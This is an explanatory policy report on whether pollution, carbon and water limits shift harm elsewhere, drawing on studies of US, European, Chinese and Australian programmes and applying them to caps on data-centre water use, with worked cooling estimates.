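Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which plants report their releases of hundreds of chemicals. Plants subject to air-pollution rules increased their releases into water by 105 per cent and their ratio of water to air releases by 177 per cent. If the two estimates apply to the same plants, air releases fell by about a quarter. The percentages do not show how much pollution moved, since a plant that released little into water could double that amount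 without adding much.

Wet scrubbers, a common pollution-control device, show how this can happen. They spray water and chemicals into exhaust gas to capture pollutants, and the plant then has to dispose of the dirty liquid. *Regulation-induced pollution substitution* (Gibson, 2016, working version) cites a power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality and discharged the waste into the Allegheny River. Water law left plenty of room for such discharges, since the priority list under the Clean Water Act contains 126 chemicals, while the inventory lists 689.

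Earlier studies mostly did not find this substitution. Greenstone (2003) found no evidence of it in the iron and steel industry, according to Gibson's review. Gamper-Rabindran (2009) found none among chemical manufacturers. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Both studies treated every plant in a county that failed the air-quality standard as regulated, but Gibson shows that only plants near the monitor that recorded the violation cut their emissions. Including the others pulls the average effect towards zero. The earlier studies also measured changes in emissions rather than their level. Plants typically cut air pollution over the first few years and then hold it steady, so the later years dilute the effect.

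These are good reasons to doubt the earlier results, but they do not prove that steel mills substituted. Gibson's estimate is an average across many industries, and some may have had little opportunity to switch. The size of the effect also depends on the equipment, so the 105 per cent figure cannot be used to predict how much electricity will replace water in a data centre's cooling system.

Gibson's estimates of leakage between plants fell with each version. Gibson (2014), *Dirty and perverse*, estimated that air emissions at the same company's unregulated plants rose by 17 per cent, enough to increase total emissions. The 2016 version reduced the rise to 13 per cent and estimated that it offset 57 per cent of the company's cuts. The abstract of the published article gives a rise of 11 per cent but doesn't give a figure for the offset. If nothing else in the calculation changed, the offset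 would be about 48 per cent. A modest rise at each unregulated plant can cancel a large part of the saving when a company owns several unregulated plants for every regulated one.

Leakage was larger under the Act's rules on ozone, the main ingredient of smog. *Intrafirm Leakage* (Soliman, 2020) studied a 2004 tightening that brought 207 more counties under regulation. Publicly listed companies closed regulated plants or cut those plants' emissions of volatile organic compounds, which help form ozone. But they also increased emissions at existing plants in unregulated counties and opened new plants there. The added emissions fully offset the cuts.

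The increases occurred only in industries whose products are easy to transport, not in those such as cement, where transport is expensive. They also occurred only when the unregulated plant was in the same industry as the regulated one. The most productive companies expanded into unregulated counties, while the least productive simply shut regulated plants. Soliman suggests that his leakage rate exceeds Gibson's because ozone rules were more disruptive and because he traced ownership more accurately. If a study leaves out some of a company's plants, it doesn't count the emissions that moved to them.

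Even with full leakage, the ozone rules achieved something by moving emissions away from the counties with the worst air. By 2015, two-thirds of the newly regulated counties met the standard again, although other causes may have contributed. Moving the emissions may have improved health overall, depending on how many people lived downwind of the plants that expanded.

### Carbon markets in Europe and the United States

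The strongest evidence against large leakage comes from the EU ETS, the European carbon market. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, matched regulated French manufacturers with unregulated ones in the same industries and followed them from 1996 to 2012. Regulated firms cut emissions relative to their matches by 14 per cent in the market's first phase (2005 to 2007) and 16 per cent in its second (2008 to 2012), with no detectable fall in output or employment.

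The firms appear to have invested in cleaner production. Their capital stock grew by 8 to 10 per cent relative to the comparison group, and they spent more on equipment such as efficient boilers. They did not buy a larger share of their energy as electricity, which would have moved emissions to power plants.

Colmer and colleagues looked for leakage through several routes. A firm that outsourced its dirtiest work would probably import more, but the estimated rise was 4.5 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the largest plausible rise would explain only about a tenth of the fall in emissions per unit of value added (output excluding bought-in materials). A firm that lost customers to unregulated competitors should have shrunk, but they found no sign of that. Shifts between a firm's own plants cannot explain the result, because they added up emissions across the whole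 firm.

Colmer and colleagues could have missed some loss of customers, because their estimate of the change in value added in the first phase is imprecise. The estimate is −5 per cent, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 20 per cent to a rise of about 12 per cent. The cut in emissions was also no longer statistically significant when they halved the sample by keeping only the most closely balanced pairs.

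Studies of other countries agree more about the economic effects than about emissions. In Colmer and colleagues' review, researchers repeatedly found no harm to manufacturers' economic performance, which is indirect evidence that production did not move elsewhere. But they found lower emissions in Norway and no reduction in Germany or Lithuania. Where a rule did not change what firms emitted, the absence of leakage does not show that the rule can cut emissions without moving them. Even where firms did cut, the waterbed effect means total emissions fell only if the overall cap was below what Europe would have emitted anyway.

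American power plants show more leakage. Since 2009, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) has required plants of 25 MW or more in a group of north-eastern states to hold carbon permits. *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found that coal-fired generation fell inside the group and gas-fired generation rose in the surrounding area. *Cap-and-trade, clean energy, and negative leakage* (Stump, 2025), an undergraduate thesis that builds on their work, reports that Fell and Maniloff calculated a cut of 8.8 million tons of carbon dioxide inside RGGI and an increase of 4.5 million in Pennsylvania and Ohio, for a net saving of 4.3 million tons and a leakage rate of 51 per cent.

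Leakage was probably much higher when measured in electricity rather than carbon. Gas plants emit about 42 per cent as much carbon as coal plants for the same output, according to the emission factors used by Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid. If gas plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio had replaced all the lost coal power, the carbon leakage rate would have been about 42 per cent. A rate of 51 per cent suggests that nearly all the generation moved, and that the carbon saving came from the switch to a cleaner fuel. If coal plants had replaced the lost power instead, there would have been little or no carbon saving.

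Other work on RGGI is less consistent. RGGI's own monitoring found that power from outside sources serving the region rose by only 1.2 per cent between 2006–2008 and 2009–2011, while the emissions from producing it fell by 9.2 per cent. This before-and-after comparison does not separate RGGI's effect from those of cheap shale gas and a recession, which were reducing coal use across the country in those years. Outside emissions could therefore have fallen even if RGGI was pushing them up. Power Magazine reported that New York's grid operator tested whether higher permit prices coincided with larger power flows from Pennsylvania and found no evidence of leakage. The test covered only the programme's early years, when the cap was loose. The states cut the cap from 165 million to 91 million permits in 2014.

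Munasib compared the RGGI states with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble them, a method called synthetic control. Emissions from coal fell, but the region's total emissions from power generation did not. There was also some leakage to neighbouring states, and by this estimate the region had no overall reduction to offset it.

Stump looked for negative leakage, in which demand from the RGGI states would encourage neighbours to build wind and solar farms. Solar generation in Pennsylvania and Ohio rose by 226 per cent relative to states further away, but neither state had a commercial solar plant before 2007, so almost any construction would produce a large percentage increase. The increase in wind power was not statistically significant, while gas generation clearly grew.

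### Exempting small emitters

All these programmes except the Clean Air Act set a formal size threshold. Exempting small emitters saves governments the cost of monitoring them, but it leaves some producers unregulated in the same country, and sometimes the same company, as regulated ones. Kurz (2024) studies this problem in *Within-country leakage due to the exemption of small emitters from emissions pricing*.

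The Top 1,000 programme exempted every firm that used less than 180,000 tonnes of coal equivalent in 2004, and the affiliates and competitors that took over production were mostly below that threshold. In Chen and colleagues' model, lowering the threshold saves more energy, but at about the same cost per unit saved as giving the existing firms stricter quotas. A government with few inspectors might therefore prefer stricter quotas, which add no firms to inspect. In the model, extending the limit to affiliates saves more energy for the same cost. Fewer than 2,500 firms qualified as affiliates, whereas the programme's later expansion covered about 16,000 firms.

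Thresholds in the EU ETS apply to each installation. Colmer and colleagues give the example of two firms that can each burn 30 MW of fuel. One has plants of 25 MW and 5 MW, so its larger plant exceeds the 20 MW threshold and needs permits. The other has two plants of 15 MW and needs none. About 40 per cent of the regulated French firms had some exempt emissions, but on average the market covered 88 per cent of a firm's total. According to Soliman, an earlier version of the study found significant cuts only at firms whose plants were all regulated. That could be a sign of leakage to exempt plants, but the evidence for leakage was not statistically significant.

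A threshold for data centres would be easier to avoid than the one for China's Top 1,000 list. That list used energy records from two years before the announcement, so no firm could escape it by cutting its energy use. Limits on data centres often apply to buildings that do not exist yet. Under a rule like New York's, which begins at 50 MW, a company that wants 90 MW could plan two 45 MW sites unless the state counts them together. Splitting a project means paying for more land, substations and staff, so it is most attractive when the alternative is not to build.

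### How the estimates apply to cloud companies

None of these studies covers data centres. The table lists each leakage rate with the main reason a cloud company with many sites might behave differently.

| Study | Leakage rate | Difference for a cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 64%, calculated from their model | Its other sites may be as large as the capped one |
| Gibson, 2016 version | 57%, within the company | It can often replace water with electricity and stay where it is |
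| Soliman | About 100%, within the company | It is adding sites quickly, so it can redirect new construction |
| Fell and Maniloff | 51% | Computing can move beyond neighbouring states |
| Colmer and colleagues | None detected | A local cap may cover few of its sites and offer no permits to buy |

Computing is likely to have high leakage because it is highly exposed to trade, meaning that customers can easily obtain it from elsewhere. Soliman found leakage only where goods were cheap to transport, and data are cheaper to transport than steel or chemicals. Even work that needs a quick reply can usually move to a neighbouring county or state. A border adjustment, which charges importers for emissions abroad, has no obvious equivalent between two counties.

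The cost of complying also affects whether firms leave, which makes the European result a poor guide to a strict local cap. A French manufacturer that found it expensive to cut emissions could buy permits instead, at a price that never exceeded $53 per tonne. It also received most of its permits free. It could sell any it did not need, so it still had a reason to pollute less, but its total costs rose little and it had less reason to leave. Colmer and colleagues could not test how much the free permits mattered. A firm under a Chinese energy quota could not buy permits to use more, and neither can a data centre whose water utility refuses to supply more. If a county lets existing data centres keep their past water use but gives new ones no allowance, the existing sites will probably stay and the growth will go elsewhere.

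The amount of spare capacity at affiliates limited the leakage in China. The affiliates were small, and Chen and colleagues found that the larger ones expanded more. A cloud company's other sites may be as big as the one under the cap, so more work could move. But those sites may already be full, in which case little can move until the company builds more, and shortages of chips or grid power could delay that for years. Leakage may therefore start low and rise later, whereas a factory with idle machines can respond at once.

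Of these results, Soliman's on new plants is the most relevant to a moratorium or a cap on new sites, because a company that has not started building gives up little by choosing another county. Chen and colleagues' result is the best guide to a limit on existing sites, because it concerns a quota on quantity and companies that could make the same product elsewhere. A leakage rate of about 60 per cent is a reasonable starting point for such a limit. The estimate should be higher if the company has room at other sites, and lower if it can cheaply save the resource at the capped site.

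Researchers who apply difference-in-differences to data centres will struggle to find an unaffected comparison group, because a few companies own much of the capacity and each can move work among its own sites. If a company responds to a cap in one county by moving a project to the next, researchers comparing the two counties will count the project both as a saving in the first and as normal growth in the second. Company-wide totals, like those in the French study, would avoid that error but would still miss customers who moved to a competitor.

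## What water limits did to power plants and farms

A data centre that reaches a water limit can usually keep running by using more electricity for cooling. Operators of coal-fired power plants have faced the same choice for decades, on a larger scale. When a government restricts river water, farmers can pump groundwater instead, and when it pays for better equipment, they can use the water they save to grow more.

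### Air-cooled coal plants in China

A coal plant boils water into steam, which turns a turbine and then enters a condenser that cools it back into water. The cooler the condenser, the lower the pressure the steam has to push against as it leaves the turbine (the backpressure), and the more electricity the turbine produces from each tonne of coal. Most plants cool the condenser with water. An air-cooled plant uses large fans instead, which take some of the plant's own power. Air also cools the condenser less well than evaporating water does, so the backpressure rises and the turbine produces less. The plant then has to burn more coal to deliver the same electricity.

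China built air-cooled power plants rapidly from the mid-2000s, many of them in its dry northwest. *Water-Carbon Trade-off in China's Coal Power Industry* (Zhang, Anadon and colleagues, 2014) reports that these plants had a capacity of 112 gigawatts by the end of 2012, or 14 per cent of China's thermal generating capacity. Compared with water-cooled plants producing the same power, they saved 832 to 942 million cubic metres of water in 2012, about 60 per cent of what Beijing uses in a year. They also emitted an extra 24.3 to 31.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which was 0.7 to 1.0 per cent of the Chinese power sector's emissions. That is 26 to 38 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each cubic metre of water saved. The extra emissions largely cancelled the carbon savings from China's policy of closing small, outdated coal plants.

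It is hard to say how much of this a legal limit caused. Zhang and colleagues describe air cooling as a response to water scarcity. But China also required new coal plants in its dry northern regions to use it, and the World Resources Institute's *Opportunities to Reduce Water Use and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* describes mandatory national limits on water withdrawal. The government wrote these rules because water was scarce, so the two causes overlap almost completely.

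The price of water is easier to rule out as the reason for air cooling. Emitting 30 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each cubic metre of water saved means burning about 11 kilograms of good coal. Chinese businesses paid about $0.50 for a cubic metre of water in 2015, so the savings on water would have covered the extra fuel only if coal cost less than about $45 a tonne. Coal generally cost more than that in 2012, and air-cooled plants are also more expensive to build.

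The rate of 26 to 38 kilograms does not apply to data centres, because dry cooling there does not make a turbine less efficient. The trade-off also depends on the power supply. If a data centre in northern China switches to dry cooling and draws its extra electricity from air-cooled coal plants, those plants evaporate little additional water, and nearly all of the burden shifts to carbon emissions.

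### How the trade-off varies around the world

In *Global assessment of the carbon–water tradeoff of dry cooling*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to 177 GW of dry-cooled generating units operating worldwide in 2015, 86 per cent of it at coal plants. They compared dry cooling with once-through and recirculating cooling. A once-through plant takes in river or sea water, warms it and returns nearly all of it. A recirculating plant reuses its water and loses part of it to evaporation, usually in a cooling tower.

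Dry cooling adds 39 million tonnes of carbon dioxide compared with once-through cooling and 34 million tonnes compared with recirculating cooling. The table shows each figure divided by the water dry cooling saves each year.

| Alternative to dry cooling | Water saved (cubic metres) | Extra carbon dioxide per cubic metre |
|---|---|---|
| Once-through, counting withdrawal | 75 billion | 0.5 kg |
| Once-through, counting consumption | 0.4 billion | 98 kg |
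| Recirculating, on either count | 1.3 to 1.9 billion | 18 to 26 kg |

Dry cooling can look almost free or very expensive for the same plants, depending on how water use is counted. A rule that counts withdrawals will make it look cheap wherever the alternative is once-through cooling, even though the river gains little water.

Dry cooling reduces a plant's output by about 1 to 15 per cent, and heat explains most of the variation. Units that lose at least 7.5 per cent make up about 80 per cent of dry-cooled capacity in Africa but only 1 per cent in Europe. Worldwide, the share of capacity losing that much is about 85 per cent from June to August and 8 to 13 per cent in the other seasons. Qin and colleagues project that the average loss will rise from 6.4 per cent in the 2020s to 8.4 per cent in the 2090s if warming is severe. Many places that are short of water are also hot, so dry cooling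 often cuts output most where people need it most. A dry-cooled data centre that buys power from dry-cooled plants needs the most electricity on the same hot afternoons that the plants produce the least.

Both estimates assume that the same plants would otherwise have run with water cooling, but some might not have been built at all. If 34 million tonnes is a 6 per cent increase, the plants would have emitted roughly 570 million tonnes with water cooling. Where a coal plant could be built only with dry cooling because the local river had too little water, dry cooling could have added all of that plant's carbon dioxide emissions, minus what other plants would have emitted to serve the same customers. The same uncertainty applies to data centres that use dry cooling because of a water limit.

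Some plants could avoid the trade-off by cooling with wastewater or salty groundwater. Qin and colleagues mapped these sources within 25 kilometres of plants in water-scarce areas that would lose a lot of output under dry cooling. Wastewater already available for reuse and some salty groundwater could meet all the cooling needs of about 25 per cent of that capacity. If the plants could use all the wastewater produced nearby, the share would rise to 85 per cent. Storing carbon dioxide underground would help fewer of them. Of the 141 GW without enough alternative water, only 19.5 GW is within 25 kilometres of a suitable storage site.

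Data centres can use treated wastewater too, so a cap on drinking water may push them towards a substitute that does little harm. But treating wastewater takes energy, and if a town currently returns it to a river, evaporating it in a cooling tower leaves less for users downstream.

### Pricing water, air pollution or both

A power system can also save water by generating electricity elsewhere. A model of China's coal plants in 2030 shows how this can conflict with efforts to clean the air. The model finds the lowest total cost by varying where plants run, what cooling and pollution controls they have, and how much power flows between regions. That cost includes a charge for water, weighted by local scarcity, and a charge for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, weighted by population density. The charges start at their 2015 levels of about $0.50 per cubic metre of water and $200 per ton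 of pollutant.

When the pollution charge alone rises twentyfold, the weighted measure of air pollution falls by about 40 per cent in the model's middle scenario, but the weighted measure of water use rises by 16 per cent. The crowded eastern and central regions close coal plants and import power from the northwest and northeast, where fewer people breathe the smoke but water is scarcer. Carbon emissions fall by half in the east and rise by 16 per cent in the northwest.

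A twentyfold rise in the water charge alone has the opposite effect on where power is generated. Plants install more dry cooling and the northwest stops exporting power, so weighted water use falls by 30 per cent. But more coal generation stays close to large populations, where its pollution does more harm.

Raising both charges reduces both kinds of harm. The best results come from a fivefold rise in each, which in the model moves generation from provinces that are both dry and polluted to others on the same regional grid. National carbon emissions barely change in any of these cases. Dry cooling makes plants 1 to 2 per cent less efficient, but higher charges also favour larger plants that burn less coal. Total electricity demand and the amount of wind and solar power have a much bigger effect on carbon.

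Because this is a simulation, price is the cause by design. The model also has a single planner minimising cost for the whole country, which is not how Chinese provinces make decisions. It may better describe a cloud company choosing among several regions. If one state charged a lot for water, the company would compare that charge with costs everywhere else, including places where the air is already bad and pollution costs nothing.

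### The American rule on cooling water

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) weighed a similar trade-off before imposing a limit, and decided against a uniform one. Section 316(b) of the Clean Water Act requires cooling-water intakes to use the best technology available for minimising environmental harm. Intakes trap fish against their screens and draw eggs and larvae into the plant. The Congressional Research Service's *Cooling Water Intake Structures* explains that recirculating systems prevent most of this damage because they take in much less water. In 2014, 63 per cent of the generating units covered by the rule used once-through cooling and 27 per cent used recirculating systems.

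But a recirculating system returns much less of the water it withdraws. Based on Qin and colleagues' figures, it withdraws about a fiftieth as much water as a once-through system but consumes more than twice as much. Requiring plants to recirculate would therefore protect fish at the intake but leave less water in the river. It would also reduce the electricity a plant can sell, because the pumps and fans need power.

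In 2011, the EPA proposed a rule for about 1,150 existing power plants and factories. It acknowledged that recirculating systems protect aquatic life best, but it declined to require them everywhere. It cited the energy that the cooling equipment would use and the air pollution from fossil fuel plants burning more to make up for that energy. It also cited a lack of land at some sites and the short remaining life of some plants. The final rule in 2014 kept this position and gave plants several cheaper ways to comply.

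Concern about air pollution was probably not the only deciding factor. Industry had also warned about cost and power reliability, and even the milder final rule had estimated costs of $275 million a year against benefits of $33 million. Environmental groups challenged the rule in court. This rulemaking is evidence of how a regulator can take a spillover into account, but not of how plants would have responded to a strict mandate.

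The rule shows why a limit on data centres' water use has to match the harm it is meant to reduce. A data centre that cools with seawater and returns it may withdraw a lot of water but consume almost none. A limit on withdrawal could push it towards cooling towers, which would increase consumption. That might be a good trade if the concern is marine life, but not if it is water supply. The EPA's worry about retrofitting old plants applies less to data centres, because many are still being planned.

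### The cap on Australian rivers

The Murray-Darling Basin in south-eastern Australia contains almost three-quarters of the country's irrigated land. An official audit found that users were diverting 80 per cent of the available river flow, according to the Murray-Darling Basin Commission's *Inquiry Into future water supplies for Australia's rural industries and communities* (2003). The audit projected that diversions would grow by 14.5 per cent if people used all their existing entitlements. In 1995 governments capped diversions at the volume users would have taken with 1993/94 levels of development, adjusted for each year's weather. The cap became permanent in 1997. Nobody had to cut back, but anyone starting a new irrigation project had to buy an entitlement from someone else or save water.

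The cap did not cover groundwater. Groundwater use in the basin rose from 1,200 billion litres in 1994/95 to 1,703 billion in 2006/07, as Nevill (2009) reports in *Managing Cumulative Impacts*. An official technical group concluded in 2004 that rising groundwater use had compromised the cap's intended outcomes. CEDA, an Australian economic think tank, calls the case the most notorious example of regulation inadvertently increasing groundwater use.

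The timing suggests that drought was the larger cause. In 1999/2000, more than four years after the interim cap began, groundwater use was 1,100 billion litres, slightly less than before. It grew over the next seven years, when the basin was very dry. In the lower Murrumbidgee valley, pumping increased by about 50 per cent in the two years to mid-2003 because drought had reduced the supply of river water. By 2006/07 river diversions across the basin had fallen to 5,234 billion litres, the lowest on record and less than half their 1994/95 level.

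Evidence on whether the increase lasted is mixed. *Groundwater Videos* reports that groundwater use averaged 1,335 billion litres a year from 2003 to 2017, only 11 per cent above the 1994/95 figure. But farmers who have paid for a well can keep using it when the rain returns, and *Surface water and groundwater connectivity in the Murray-Darling Basin* (Ross and Williams, 2024) warns that pumping could stay high after a drought, as it did after those of the 1980s and 1990s.

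The cap probably pushed some users towards groundwater, partly through price. It made river water scarcer and encouraged a market in it, which gave farmers a reason to sell their river water and pump groundwater instead. Nevill cites a Queensland government estimate for the aquifer beneath the Dumaresq River. If farmers could sell river water for $100 per million litres, the extra pumping would lower the water table by a further 34 metres.

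Diversions averaged about 11,400 billion litres a year, so growth of 14.5 per cent would have added about 1,650 billion. If the cap prevented all of that growth and caused the whole 503 billion litre rise in groundwater use, the leakage rate was roughly 30 per cent. The true rate of leakage to groundwater is probably lower because drought caused much of the rise, although drought would also have limited some of the growth in diversions.

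That calculation leaves out other ways around the cap. In Queensland's lower Balonne valley, the capacity of dams built away from the river rose from 247 billion litres in 1994 to 827 billion in 1999. Nevill blames the state government, which was slow to apply the cap and licensed more diversions. The increase was due to poor enforcement as much as to a gap in the rule.

Some of the extra groundwater also came from the rivers that the cap was meant to protect. Pumping lowers the water table, so less groundwater seeps into rivers or more river water leaks into the ground. Nevill quotes an estimate that each 1,000 litres of pumping reduces river flow by 600 litres. Parliament of Australia's *Ground water* gives a lower figure from the national science agency, CSIRO, which believes that river supplies fall by about a quarter of the volume pumped. At those rates, 503 billion litres of extra pumping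 would eventually take between about 125 and 300 billion litres a year from the rivers, or 1 to 3 per cent of the capped volume. The full effect can take decades to appear.

Australia has since set limits on groundwater too. The limits for the basin total 3,494 billion litres a year, more than two and a half times average use, so they do not restrict use across the basin as a whole, though limits on particular aquifers may restrict use there.

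A data centre that loses access to a city's water could likewise drill its own well. If the city draws on the same aquifer, its metered water use would fall, but the data centre would still slowly deplete the city's supply.

### Efficient irrigation in Kansas

Governments often subsidise better irrigation equipment in the hope of saving water without a cap, but the savings can disappear. Part of the water that escapes from a leaky system seeps back to an aquifer or river where someone else can use it, so stopping the leaks does not save that part. A farmer who needs less water for each field can also use the remainder to grow more.

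Suppose a farmer pumps 100 units of water. Crops take up 60, another 10 evaporate and 30 seep back into the aquifer. With better equipment, the farmer can supply the same crops by pumping 75 units, of which 5 evaporate and 10 seep back. Pumping has fallen by 25 units, but consumption has fallen by only 5, from 70 to 65. If the farmer then pumps the full 100 units again to irrigate more land, consumption rises to about 87 units, so the aquifer loses more water than it did with the old equipment.

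Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell (2014), in *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?*, tested this in western Kansas. Farmers there water their fields with centre pivots, long sprinkler arms that rotate around a well. State and national programmes helped pay to replace traditional sprinklers with nozzles that hang closer to the crop, so that less water evaporates or blows away. Groundwater extraction increased after the conversion, partly because farmers changed which crops they grew. In *Paradox on the plains*, Lin (2013), who co-wrote the study, calls such incentive programmes "a well-intentioned policy gone awry".

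Kansas also limited total water use in one high-priority area, Sheridan 6. A plan the state approved in December 2012 allowed farmers there 55 inches (140 centimetres) of water over five years, about 20 per cent less than they had used in the past. Groundwater use fell by 34 per cent, according to AgManager.info, a farm economics site run by Kansas State University.

The legal limit cannot directly explain the whole fall, because farmers used less than it allowed. If 55 inches over five years was a 20 per cent cut, past use was about 69 inches, and a 34 per cent cut would bring it down to about 45. Some farmers may have saved part of their allowance for a dry year, and the weather may have helped. Two farm businesses in the state's Water Conservation Areas, which landowners join voluntarily, also cut their use, by 22.9 and 42.6 per cent. Volunteers are likely to be the farmers who can save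 water most easily, though, so their results are weak evidence of what others would do without a mandate.

The subsidies resemble an intensity standard for data centres, and the Sheridan 6 limit resembles an absolute cap. But the reason efficiency backfired on farms applies only to some data centres. Water often limits how much a Kansas farmer can grow, so better equipment lets the farmer expand. For most data centres, cooling is a small share of total cost, and saving water will not by itself lead an operator to build more. It could at a site whose size is limited by its water supply, such as the one in Indiana that may have to wait until 2031 for its full allocation. If cooling there used half as much water per unit of computing, the operator could install twice as many servers, which would roughly double electricity use without reducing water use.

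## Engineering estimates of the trade-off between water and electricity in cooling

Evaporating water saves electricity at a data centre, as it does at a coal plant. How much it saves determines whether a water cap reduces total water use or mostly moves the burden to the power supply. The saving depends on the cooling equipment, the weather and how warm the servers can run.

### Four ways to release the heat

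Dry cooling equipment works best when the dry-bulb temperature, which an ordinary thermometer shows, is low. Evaporative equipment depends instead on the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that air can reach as water evaporates into it. The two temperatures are equal in saturated air, but on a 40 °C desert afternoon the wet-bulb temperature may be close to 20 °C, so evaporation can cool a building even when the outside air alone is too hot to do so.

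Operators have four main systems to choose from, and often combine them:

- A **cooling tower** passes air over warm liquid from the building, or over coils that contain it, while some water evaporates. Towers work in most climates and typically use water all year.
- **Evaporative assistance** adds water only in hot weather. Amazon describes pulling outside air straight past its servers about 90 per cent of the time. Above roughly 85 °F (29 °C), the air first passes through a wet, sponge-like material that cools it by five to ten degrees.
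- A **dry cooler** pumps liquid through a radiator while fans blow air across it. It consumes no water but cannot cool the liquid below the dry-bulb temperature. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a fan that turns 25 per cent faster on a hot day draws almost twice as much power.
- A **chiller** is a refrigeration machine. Its compressor pushes heat from cool liquid out into warmer air, so it works in any weather, but it uses the most electricity and adds heat of its own. Some chillers release their heat through a radiator and others through a cooling tower, so a site with chillers may still evaporate water.

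In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) simulated liquid-cooled servers in 57 cities, using either cooling towers or dry coolers, with chillers as backup. They varied the temperature of the water entering the server racks from 20 to 50 °C. The table combines their results with company figures that Han and colleagues collected.

| System | Annual PUE | Annual WUE (litres per kWh) | Peak day compared with average day |
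|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | 1.07 to 1.18, simulated | 0.38 to 2.63, simulated | 2 to 2.5 times |
| Evaporative assistance | 1.08 to 1.14, two large companies | 0.1 to 0.2 | 6 to 8 times, and 30 at one cold site |
| Dry cooler, no chiller needed | 1.07 to 1.08, simulated | 0 | No water |
| Dry cooler with chillers | Up to 1.19, simulated | 0 | No water |

The simulated PUE figures assume very efficient electrical equipment, so many real sites will do worse.

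Two Nevada sites run by the same company show the trade-off more clearly than company averages do. The site that mostly avoids evaporative cooling has an annual PUE 6.4 to 10.2 per cent higher than the site that relies on it heavily. In Han and colleagues' company averages, one large company has a PUE of 1.08 and a WUE of 0.14, while a company that rents out data-centre space is worse on both measures, at 1.40 and 0.82, probably because its buildings, climates and customers differ.

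Climate affects how much water and electricity cooling uses. Amazon's evaporatively assisted cooling needs water for only 3 per cent of the year in Ohio, but the company expects it to need water for up to 13 per cent in north-west Louisiana. Zhang and colleagues find that cooling towers use the most water in hot, dry regions, because dry air takes up water faster. In cold regions the air carries away more of the heat directly. Evaporation also keeps its energy advantage over the widest range of conditions in dry regions, so it tends to save the most electricity where water is scarcest.

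Water use also depends on the air temperature at which the towers are set to start using water. In the simulations, the median WUE is 1.21 if they start at 1 °C, 0.37 at 20 °C and 0.03 at 30 °C. Two sites with identical equipment and weather can therefore differ widely in water use.

### What a closed loop does not settle

A closed loop inside the building covers only the first stage of cooling. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, describes two common designs, one that cools the air at the back of each rack and one that pipes liquid directly to the chips. Both need an external system to release the heat.

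That external system can have its own closed loop and still evaporate water. Zhang and colleagues simulated "closed-circuit" towers, in which the coolant stays inside a sealed coil while pumps spray separate water over the outside. An operator could truthfully describe such a site as closed-loop while it evaporated more than 2 litres per kWh.

The term "closed-loop" can also mislead researchers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts the on-site water use of a Texas computing cluster at zero because its cooling is closed-loop. That figure is correct if dry coolers release the heat, but too low if a cooling tower does.

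### A worked example for 100 megawatts

Suppose a data centre's computing equipment draws a constant 100 MW, or 876 GWh a year. Its total operational water use is:

Total water = computing electricity × (WUE + PUE × w)

Here w is the water that power plants consume per kWh. Giving up evaporation lowers WUE and raises PUE, so total water falls as long as w is below a break-even value:

Break-even w = WUE saved ÷ PUE added

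In the first case, the operator replaces cooling towers with dry cooling. The towers have a WUE of 1.2, the value Han and colleagues use for planning, which is close to the median in the simulations. PUE starts at 1.09, the large operator's figure from the first section, and rises to 1.20, the same 10 per cent increase as in the Nevada comparison.

The second case replaces evaporative assistance with chillers. It starts from Amazon's worldwide WUE of 0.12 in 2025, with water in use for 10 per cent of the year. Amazon puts the extra electricity for chillers at 25 to 35 per cent. If the increase is 30 per cent during those hours only, and the PUE is 1.1, the switch adds 0.033 to the annual PUE.

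Both cases assume that the power supply uses 1.29 litres of water and emits 0.332 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kWh, the values Morrison and colleagues obtained for their Texas cluster.

| Annual result | Towers to dry cooling | Evaporative assistance to chillers |
|---|---|---|
| Water saved on site | 1,051 million litres | 105 million litres |
| Electricity added | 96 GWh | 29 GWh |
| Indirect water added | 124 million litres | 37 million litres |
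| Total water saved | 927 million litres | 68 million litres |
| Carbon dioxide added | 32,000 tonnes | 9,600 tonnes |
| Carbon dioxide per cubic metre saved on site | 30 kg | 91 kg |
| Break-even w | 10.9 litres per kWh | 3.6 litres per kWh |

Total water use falls in both cases, while electricity use and carbon emissions rise. In the first case, the operator also needs an average of 11 MW more power, from the grid or from on-site generators. The second switch adds three times as much carbon per cubic metre of water saved, because the site was already using so little water. A strict cap therefore works better at sites that evaporate water all year than at sites that already do so only on the hottest days.

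The leakage rate for water is w divided by the break-even value, so it depends heavily on the power supply. The regional averages below come from ITIF, converted from gallons.

| Power supply | Litres per kWh | Leakage, towers to dry cooling | Leakage, assistance to chillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.5 | 5% | 14% |
| Texas cluster | 1.29 | 12% | 35% |
| Average US steam-driven plant | 1.8 | 16% | 49% |
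| Pacific Northwest | 7.9 | 73% | 219% |

The last row probably overstates the leakage. Most of the water in the Pacific Northwest figure evaporates from hydropower reservoirs, and it would evaporate whether or not one data centre used more electricity. If a gas plant supplied the extra power and used 1.17 litres of water per kWh, as Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid estimate, leakage in the second case would be about 32 per cent. Extra electricity demand is unlikely to cancel the water saving unless it leads to a new reservoir.

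The second case also assumes that Amazon's percentage refers to the site's total electricity use. If it refers only to the electricity used for cooling, the extra electricity and the leakage are much smaller.

Neither table shows where the water comes from. In the first case, a town short of drinking water gets the full 1,051 million litres, while the additional 124 million evaporate at power plants that may be in another river basin. Han and colleagues note that power plants mostly use water that is not fit to drink. The switch may therefore be worth more to that town than the total suggests.

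### Water on the hottest day

Han and colleagues estimate how much water a site with cooling towers needs on its hottest day. For a 100 MW computing load, they multiply an annual water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 1.2 litres per kWh by a peaking factor of 2.5, the ratio of the highest day's use to the average, which gives 3 litres per kWh. The equipment uses 2.4 million kWh a day, so the site evaporates 7.2 million litres. It discharges about a quarter of its intake as wastewater, so it needs a supply of about 9.6 million litres (2.5 million gallons) that day.

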